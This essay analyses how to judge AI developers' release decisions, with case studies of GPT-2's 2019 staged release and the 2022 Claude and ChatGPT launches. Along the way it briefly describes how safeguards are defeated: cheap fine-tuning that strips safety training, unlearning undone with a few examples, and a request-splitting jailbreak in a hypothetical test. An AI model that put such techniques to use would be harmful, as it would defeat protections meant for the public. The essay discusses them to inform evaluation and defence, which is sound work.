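# How to Judge Whether AI Developers Release Their Models Carefully

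## What a release decision involves and what "careful" could mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Z.AI train large AI models. For each new model they make a release decision, which covers who outside the company may use it, when, and with which protections. A model that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair the software and people who break into it, so the decision affects many people who have no part in making it. When *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed five years of releases, no standards body existed to define a responsible release. Companies, industry groups and regulators have since written partial standards.

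### What a developer hands over

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Run on suitable computers, the model takes in a request and produces an answer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which a developer can let people use in limited ways without giving them a copy. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

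Most people use a model as a hosted service. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user types into a web page or writes software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can add standing instructions, filters on requests and answers, usage limits and logs. It may also connect the model to tools that let it run code or search the web. Two customers of the same model may therefore be using rather different products. For Solaiman, a release also includes material that helps outsiders assess a model's risks, such as test results, and material that helps them rebuild it, such as training code. A developer can publish test results even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

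### From no release to open weights

Solaiman arranges release options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release differs from the others because it describes movement along the gradient. The developer widens access in steps, starting with weaker versions, fewer users or fewer functions, and learns from each step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Gated access, which admits only users approved by the developer or a government, can apply to hosted or downloadable models. General release, by contrast, is open to anyone who signs up or pays.

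| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still see | What it can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | All use, since only its own staff use the model | Everything |
| Hosted service | Answers through a web page or app | Requests, answers and accounts | The model, its filters and rules, any user's access, the whole service |
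| API | Answers sent to the customer's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Requests and answers, but less of what the customer's software does with them | The same, and its approval of particular applications |
| Gated download | The weights, for approved users | Who received the file | Future downloads, but no copy already handed over |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | Altered versions that people post in public | Later versions, which users may ignore |
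| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | The same | The same, and outsiders can also train a variant from scratch |

A developer has much less control over a model that people can download than over one it hosts behind an API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Removing the built-in protections from such a copy can also be cheap. The paper cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta for under $200 of computing. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, while a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this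 irreversibility as a defining feature of open weights.

Gated downloads give limited protection because an approved user can pass the file on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers gating a useful but unreliable barrier.

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model but keep them from altering or copying it. These arrangements need both use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from building a version without the use controls. Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute for either kind of control, as the chatbot DialoGPT shows. Its developers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code that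 produces text. Users could get no output unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model.

However, releasing a model's weights does not mean everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what is available and what people can use in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it took at least eight specialised Nvidia processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. That cost keeps out many university researchers. It also keeps out many amateur criminals, at least until a better-equipped group strips the safeguards and offers the modified model to others.

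### The terms that developers use

Safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks a request for a nerve-agent recipe before the model answers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists other protective measures, including removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking users' identities and helping outside defenders. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

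A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites *The International AI Safety Report* as finding that the number of companies with such a policy more than doubled during 2025. Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, such as the point at which a model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

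This kind of threshold is a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI frameworks mostly describe what a model can do, and often leave out who would misuse it and how likely that is.

A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, such as the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, whether or not it has been released, such as having it write the company's code. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal deployment than about public releases, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

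Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. If a model explains lock-picking no better than a library book, its marginal risk for lock-picking is close to zero. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

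Much depends on what counts as "without it". Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with every release, each increase can look small while the total risk grows. For example, if ten releases in a row each raise the chance of some harm by 5 per cent over the one before, the chance ends up 63 per cent higher than at the start.

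### Careful conduct and good outcomes

A developer that tests a model for months and fixes the problems it finds is more careful than one that publishes a model without testing it. This is true even if nobody misuses the untested model, while a user of the tested one discovers a harmful attack that no specialist had thought of. Solaiman likewise writes that "Responsible is distinct from safe" and suggests that responsibility could mean putting every enforceable guardrail in place before and after release.

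Whether a release was careful depends on what the developer knew at the time and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid blame by running no tests. Outcomes are also some evidence of care. If a jailbreak that has been public for a year works on a new model on its first day, that suggests that the testing was inadequate. A year without reported problems after an open-weight release is much weaker evidence, because the developer cannot see most of the use.

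An outsider can judge whether a release was careful by asking six questions. Each draws on criteria that others have published, and none requires guessing at anyone's motives.

1. Did the developer measure the danger? The six steps for marginal risk supply the basic criterion. For open weights Tse and colleagues add a harder one: the developer should test what a skilled outsider could get from the model by fine-tuning it, since tests of the model as shipped show only the least it can do.

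2. Did a prior rule govern the decision? In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation settles how much risk it will accept before it sees the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have defined protocols for "go/no-go decisions". It gave one framework 75 per cent on this point and asked for more detail on who decides, and when.

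3. Does the restriction fit the danger? Toh and Jain hold that access should narrow as a system's ability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, and they count locking down a low-risk system as a mistake in its own right. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict access or release in stages) and a red zone (suspend the release). Staff of Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote that scheme, so the company has an interest in where the lines fall.

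4. Do the safeguards hold? Members of the Frontier Model Forum test safeguards singly and in combination, with hired attackers and with rewards for people who find weaknesses. Published weights have to meet a stiffer standard. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

5. Can the developer undo the step? *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a decision which nobody can reverse calls for a more thorough assessment beforehand. A hosted model passes more easily, though a company may hesitate to withdraw a service on which thousands of customers have come to rely.

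6. Can outsiders check? Solaiman asks who conducts an audit and how much access the auditors need. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers give their reasons for going ahead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes a release memorandum that lists the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of access with and without the release, gives the evidence, and states what would reopen the decision.

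### What restriction costs

Restricting a model can be the careful choice, but it also denies some benefit to people who would have used the model well. So none of the six questions is simply whether the developer held its model back.

Restricting access to a model can affect defenders as well as attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, also had no access. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and moved to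 other companies' software. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the extra disclosures, which counts in the programme's favour. But the study measured only disclosed flaws and vendors' repairs, so it cannot show whether users became safer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues more generally that a fully closed model may reduce misuse but still leave defence dependent on one vendor's private choices.

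Withholding the weights also hurts researchers, because some work on how models function requires them. It keeps competitors from building on the model too, which may suit the developer. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial motives, as well as a fear of misuse, for offering GPT-3 only through its own servers. Shevlane answers the objection that structured access centralises power by arguing that handing out a technology gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. The reply is sound but limited, because the developer still decides alone where no such body acts.

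Withholding a model also brings less benefit once someone else has a similar one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites British government tests, published three weeks after Glasswing began, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos. Mythos kept a wide lead on another test that Mosk cites, so the time gained is open to dispute. It also matters whom the delay affects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that a release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced users while raising the total dangerous ability in the world.

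### When two questions conflict

Imagine a developer that hosts a new model with strong hacking skills. Before the release, its testers send 400 requests for working attack code. The safeguards stop 388 of them, and the developer reports a 97 per cent success rate in the system card. Outsiders cannot judge that figure without seeing the requests, which may have been crude. But suppose nine of the twelve failures relied on one trick, splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. Publishing the full test would let outsiders check the developer's claim, but it would also teach attackers who read it a working jailbreak.

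The developer could repair the weakness first and publish afterwards. It could also give the full set of requests to an independent tester and publish the method, the counts and the tester's verdict. Shevlane expects such arrangements to be possible, since some information about a model has high social value and is of little use to anyone who wants to rebuild it. The public then has to trust the tester, so it matters who chose and paid them, and whether they were free to publish an unwelcome result. With open weights, repairing first works only if the developer makes the repair before releasing the model, because copies already downloaded would keep the weakness.

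## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

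OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was unsure of the decision, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not yet have a plan to release the model in stages, and it adopted "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. The closest thing it had to an existing rule was a sentence in its Charter, written almost a year earlier. There the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, but it gave no criterion for deciding what to withhold.

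### Four versions in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | It followed research with partners, some of which made the company more cautious |
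| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the August version's |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which the company later corrected.

In May, alongside the public versions, OpenAI began sharing the larger models privately with researchers in AI and security. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, so that people without access could study the full model's output. By August, research partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin could examine the unreleased full model.

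### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2. A person generated samples and chose which ones to show readers, to imitate a real disinformation operation. In one group, 72 per cent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The result therefore describes GPT-2 working with a human editor. The model needed one, since by OpenAI's own February estimate it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and could do badly on technical ones.

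The Cornell team also asked people to rate the credibility of each version's output on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason.

Researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and produced synthetic propaganda for each, which showed that extremists could adapt the model for this purpose. OpenAI's summary included no measure of how persuasive the propaganda was or how much work it would save a group that already had willing writers.

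OpenAI fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's writing from the web pages in the training data. The detector caught about 95 per cent of the machine text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system might need 99.9 per cent or more. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website comes from a machine, and the detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 from machines and 495 from people. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning GPT-2, as the Middlebury team had done, made its text harder to detect. The team still thought that a detector could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

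### How long others took to copy it

In February, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit who did so first and to gain time for discussion. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. However, nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size.

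Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close in June and described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used this type of model. Google lent him the specialised processors for free, he spent 600 to 800 euros on other cloud services, and the work took him about 200 hours. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

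Leahy then changed his mind, and learned that his copy was poor. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two models on perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47, while the best result before GPT-2 was 99. He explained in an *Addendum* that even this weak model might help someone build a stronger one faster, and that publishing it would undercut his message. His restraint is weak evidence that withholding works, because he thought the model he withheld was less dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had already published.

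The successful copy came from Brown University, between OpenAI's August and final releases. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model scored close to GPT-2 on most of the test sets, and they published the weights.

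Withholding kept the full model from the public for more than six months. The technical barrier was lower than that delay suggests, since several organisations could have published a large model but chose not to. Hugging Face, then a small developer of language software, withheld its large version of GPT-2, and Grover's developers withheld their own large model. The delay lasted until one capable group disagreed with withholding, and more groups become capable each year. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could now train a better model for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

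### The dispute over withholding

Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the charge has lasted. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, cited GPT-2 in 2026 to argue that when OpenAI warns of a danger, investors hear how powerful its technology is. The February announcement invited suspicion because OpenAI had picked the impressive samples by hand, though it said so and called them fairly representative. But the model was a real advance. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the company, cited GPT-2's LAMBADA score as by far the closest any program had come to following a long text. A company can want attention and also be worried, and outsiders had little way to separate the two motives. They could at least check the claims about quality once OpenAI published its large set of sample texts in May.

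Other researchers objected that withholding made the work hard to reproduce. The Brown team could not tell whether they had filtered their training data as OpenAI had, because the paper gave few details and they could not reach its writers despite repeated attempts. Leahy had to guess at several training settings. OpenAI offered the smaller models, the sample texts, part of the training data and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. This was enough for studying how GPT-2 behaved, but much less useful for verifying how OpenAI had built it. It also favoured institutions that OpenAI accepted as partners over students working alone.

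The more serious complaint was that OpenAI had shown no evidence of danger. The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). It pointed out that OpenAI said it feared harmful text "at scale", but that neither the paper nor the blog post specified how much. OpenAI at first admitted the uncertainty and asked for time, and later answered more fully with the partner research.

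The Brown team argued that safety favoured release, because large language models were the best available tool for recognising machine-generated text and withholding them deprived defenders of that tool. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument and gave help with detection as one purpose of the November release. It also acknowledged that anyone who has the detector can keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flags it.

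### Was the fear foolish?

People often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, in which OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, then published it, and little happened. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of it.

That record supports the verdict less than it seems. The search covered nine months in which the full model was mostly unavailable, so it is better evidence about the smaller versions. A spammer who ran a downloaded copy at home would have left almost no trace, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. In any case, it had to decide in February 2019, when no one had experience with a public text generator this good.

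The critics have a stronger case when they say that OpenAI never measured the harm it feared. Spammers and propagandists can already hire writers, so GPT-2 added risk only to the extent that it made their work cheaper or faster. The Cornell surveys measured how credible an article was, but not how many usable articles an operator could produce in an hour with and without the model. Before February, OpenAI could have run a small trial that gave a few writers the same assignment, let half of them use GPT-2, and compared the output. Without such a trial, the best reading is that a short delay was defensible under uncertainty, but that OpenAI did too little to reduce the uncertainty before it acted.

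### What the stages could have detected

Publishing a weaker version of a model first is a test only if the feared harm could occur with that version, someone could detect the harm before the next release, and some result would stop that release.

GPT-2's public stages were poorly suited to revealing harms. A harm that needed the full model's fluency would not appear in a model half the size, and any harm that did occur would occur on private computers, where OpenAI could not monitor it. Time was less of a problem. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, and OpenAI left about three months between versions. The partners were much better placed than the public to find harms because they had the full model and could report on it before its release. Most of what OpenAI learned came from them, and it could have learned this without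 publishing the intermediate sizes.

In August, OpenAI said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model, but it did not say which findings would do so. Middlebury then showed that the model could produce extremist propaganda, and the detector fell short of the accuracy OpenAI had asked for. Either result could have been a reason to wait, but OpenAI released the full model.

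OpenAI also used the credibility scores leniently. It compared the full model with the 774-million version, which it had published three months earlier, in August, and found a gain of 0.19 points. The gain over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84 points. Most of that gain, 0.65 points, came with the August version, and there is no sign that the increase delayed that release. A rule fixed in advance, such as "we will pause if credibility rises by more than half a point over the May version", would have required a pause before both releases. Half a point is arbitrary, but critics could have argued about it beforehand.

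By November, a pause would have achieved little because the Brown copy was public and, as OpenAI noted, other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it continued the staged release to give the community a test case of the full process. The last three months of the release protected hardly anyone and served mainly as a demonstration, which was useful to later developers.

### Stages after hosted access

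OpenAI offered its next large language model, GPT-3, through its own servers. When it released GPT-2 by publishing the weights, it could vary almost nothing between public stages except the model's size. A developer that hosts its model can offer the full-strength version from the first day and vary who has access and which functions they can use. It might start with a few hundred vetted users, study their requests, fix a filter, and only later allow fine-tuning or connect the model to a web browser. Anthropic used this kind of restriction in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

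Such a stage can meet the conditions that GPT-2's public stages did not. Users have the model that the developer intends to release more widely, the developer logs their requests, and it can withdraw access if it finds a phishing campaign among them. But what the developer learns depends heavily on who has access. A hundred friendly software companies will reveal faults that matter to software companies, but very little about what a fraudster would try.

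The developer also chooses who will judge it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party deciding who receives early access. Such a "staged release board" would widen the range of uses that testers try. It would also protect auditors who might otherwise soften an unflattering report for fear of losing access to the developer's next model.

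## Claude and ChatGPT in 2022: what restraint and silence tell an outsider

OpenAI announced GPT-2 when it withheld the model, so outsiders could debate the decision from the first day. Three years later, Anthropic withheld a model that few outsiders knew about. The company, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released its own chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

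### Two chatbots and a stronger model

ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model that many of OpenAI's customers were already using. OpenAI called the chatbot a research preview and expected little of it. Willison (2023) quotes an account that says the launch was so quiet that many employees didn't notice it, including some who worked on safety. Staff who knew about it bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president soon reported that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days of its launch.

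OpenAI published no detailed safety report with ChatGPT, presumably because GPT-3.5 was already in circulation. That is defensible as far as misuse is concerned, since adding a chat window to an available model seemed to add little risk. But the launch also alarmed OpenAI's competitors, and Google created a "green lane" through its internal reviews so that it could release AI products sooner. Testing the model for harmful answers could not have revealed this effect, because it depended on how other companies reacted.

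OpenAI released ChatGPT almost casually but took much more time over GPT-4. It tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it with a system card, so it was holding back a stronger model when ChatGPT came out. This difference within one company is a reason to judge release decisions one at a time.

### What outsiders knew, and when

Anthropic explained the delay in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly, and that it had begun deploying the model now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. It also wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

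Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He estimated that the decision gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He also called the decision public and "well documented", but the main document is Anthropic's own essay, published more than three months after ChatGPT came out. NDTV still reported the story in 2026 as something Amodei had "revealed".

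Telecom Live's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* carries a press report that complicates his account. Four unnamed people told the reporters that OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot in late 2022, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately ordered staff to speed up a competing product, and that ChatGPT came out two weeks later. A copy of the report at Inside Retail agrees that Anthropic had held Claude back to do safety research. If the sources are right, news of the withheld model helped start the race that Anthropic hoped to delay.

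| What happened | When | When the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained Claude and kept it for research | Spring 2022 | March 2023, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI heard of Claude and hurried its own chatbot | November 2022 | Years later, from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI released ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The same day |
| OpenAI tested GPT-4 | The months before March 2023 | March 2023, from OpenAI |
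| Anthropic lost a possible lead in consumer AI | From late 2022 | February 2026, as Amodei's estimate |

### Costly signals

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used these releases to ask how a company can convince others that it means to be careful. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published their paper, *Decoding Intentions*. Toner also sat on OpenAI's board.

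Any company can claim to care about safety, so an outsider learns little from the claim alone. A costly signal is more informative because a less careful company would lose too much by imitating it. CSET defines such signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. It distinguishes four kinds, three of which involve some loss even when the sender keeps its word. The scheme grew out of research on international conflict, where, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out, failing to signal credibly can end in war.

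| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later gains can offset the price | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

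A company that expects no lasting damage from breaking a promise can make the promise freely, so it does little to bind the company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic itself narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Claude's delayed release as an instalment cost. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and showed that it wanted to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They treated the GPT-4 system card as OpenAI's attempt to send a signal. Researchers interested in the model's risks received it well, but it was less effective as a wider sign of commitment to safety because the ChatGPT launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI was also facing criticism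 over copyright, its data labellers' working conditions, and how easily its products could be jailbroken.

The verdict on Anthropic depends on whether it ever recovers the revenue it lost by delaying. If a reputation for caution later attracts staff, investors and business customers, it offsets some of the loss, and a company with no special concern for safety might consider the delay a good investment. Amodei rejects this reading, arguing that warning people about your own product is poor marketing, and that Anthropic has also angered its chip suppliers and opposed the American government on AI policy. He says one such act might have a selfish explanation, but it is hard to explain all of them that way. His argument fails if the acts all build the same reputation, because a single selfish explanation would then cover them.

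OpenAI also gave up revenue and gave rivals time to catch up by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it. If forgone sales are evidence of Anthropic's care, they should count as some evidence of OpenAI's.

### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper in an email obtained by the New York Times and described in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. He wrote that the paper endangered OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, as Futurism also reported. Toner defended it as academic work. According to a New Yorker report summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then tried to force her off the board by setting directors against one another. In November 2023 the board dismissed him instead, and he returned within five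 days.

People disagree about how much the paper mattered. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said in May 2024 that it brought matters to a head, but that the four directors who fired Altman had stopped believing him after years of misleading explanations. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought Altman used the paper as a pretext to remove Toner, which would have given him a temporary majority to appoint friendly directors. OpenAI disputes Toner's account. In *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), its director Bret Taylor replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and cleared Altman of wrongdoing, and that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for his return. Most of those employees could not know what Altman had told the board, so their support does not show whether he misled it.

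Two of the allegations concern release decisions. Quartz reported Toner's claim that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. If this is accurate, even the directors overseeing the company could not rely on a simple statement about safety approval.

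### Why silence can be bad news

Most developers say less than an outsider would like, so it matters what their silence means. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if a seller can prove its product is good and chooses not to, buyers should suspect it is bad.

Imagine four AI developers whose true care, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each knows its own score. Customers know the four scores, but not which developer has which. A developer can publish a report that proves its score or stay silent, but it cannot fake a report. Customers credit every silent developer with the average score of the silent group, and each developer wants as much credit as it can get.

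At first all four developers are silent, and customers credit each with the average, 50. If a report costs nothing, the developers at 80 and 60 both gain by publishing. The average of the remaining two is then 30, so the developer at 40 gains by publishing too. Self-interest is enough to make these three publish, without a conscience or a law. Only the developer at 20 stays silent, so customers know it is at 20.

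Now suppose that publishing a report takes away the equivalent of 15 points. The developer at 80 still publishes, because 80 minus 15 is 65, which is more than the silent average of 50. That average then drops to 40. The developer at 60 also publishes, because it would end up with 45, and the average drops to 30. The developer at 40 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 25.

If publishing costs 25, the process stops sooner. The developer at 80 publishes and keeps 55. The developers that haven't published then average 40. The developer at 60 would keep only 35 if it published, so it stays silent, and customers treat it like the developers at 20 and 40.

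| Cost of a report | Who publishes | Who stays silent | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 60 and 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 60 and 80 | 20 and 40 | An average of 30 |
| 25 | 80 | 20, 40 and 60 | An average of 40 |

When reports are costly, the better developers in the silent group get less credit than they deserve, and the worst get more. In the last row, the developer at 60 loses 20 points of credit and the developer at 20 gains 20.

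The results also depend on what customers expect at the start. If a report costs 25 but customers assume from the beginning that a silent developer scores 30, the developer at 60 now does better by publishing, since 60 minus 25 is 35. The two that stay silent average 30, as customers assumed. With a cost of 15 and an initial assumption of 20, even the developer at 40 publishes. Customers who are suspicious of silence therefore get more reports at the same cost per report.

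### Where the argument fails for AI

The argument assumes that nobody can fake a report. But a developer can write "we tested this model extensively" whether or not the tests were any good. If a careless developer can publish the same sentence as a careful one, customers learn nothing from it and should assume both take average care. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Faking is harder when an outside tester has real access, or when the developer describes its methods in enough detail for other researchers to repeat them.

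Some accurate reports also do harm. Details of jailbreak tests would help attackers, and a description of how a model reached its abilities would help competitors. In an extreme case, Anthropic's in 2022, even announcing that it was holding back a powerful chatbot would have shown every rival that such a chatbot was possible, and so risked starting the race it wanted to avoid. A company in that position can't show outsiders that it is being careful without taking that risk.

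Lawyers have reasons of their own to recommend silence. A regulator or an opponent in court can use a written admission that a product has a known fault, and Altman's complaint about Toner's paper shows how an open investigation makes candour look risky. More careful developers may face more of this risk, because a developer that tests more finds more faults to admit. In the example, the most careful developer, at 80, would stop publishing if the harm from publishing a report exceeded 30 points while the others were silent, and outsiders could then no longer tell that it was the most careful.

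Finally, the audience may not reward openness. Suppose customers choose a chatbot mainly for its quality and price, so that ten points of credit for care are worth only one point to the developer. The developer at 80 would gain 30 points of credit by speaking first, but they would be worth only 3 points to it, so it would not give up 15 points to get them. ChatGPT won a million users in five days without a detailed safety report.

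Outsiders should judge a developer's silence by what it leaves out. A developer that will not publish its jailbreak prompts may have a good reason. It is much harder to justify not saying whether outsiders tested the model, who they were, and how long they had. These facts take little effort to publish and give attackers almost nothing, and the named testers can contradict a false account. It is similarly hard to justify releasing a model without a summary of its test results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025.

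### Was the Claude delay a signal at all?

Withholding a model can signal caution only to people who know the model exists. During 2022, hardly anyone outside the industry could tell that Anthropic had a chatbot to withhold, so outsiders could learn nothing from its silence about Claude. OpenAI reportedly did hear of the model and seems to have seen it as a competitive threat. The public learned of the restraint only after it had ended, and from Anthropic, which stood to gain from the story.

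The delay would also have looked the same if it had happened for ordinary business reasons. The model may not have been good enough to sell, or Anthropic may have lacked the filters, billing system and staff that a public service needs. It may also have been short of computing power. Every conversation occupies expensive processors, and a young company that needs them for research may be unable to serve a million users. Anthropic's statement that it decided to "prioritize" safety research over deployment is compatible with such a shortage.

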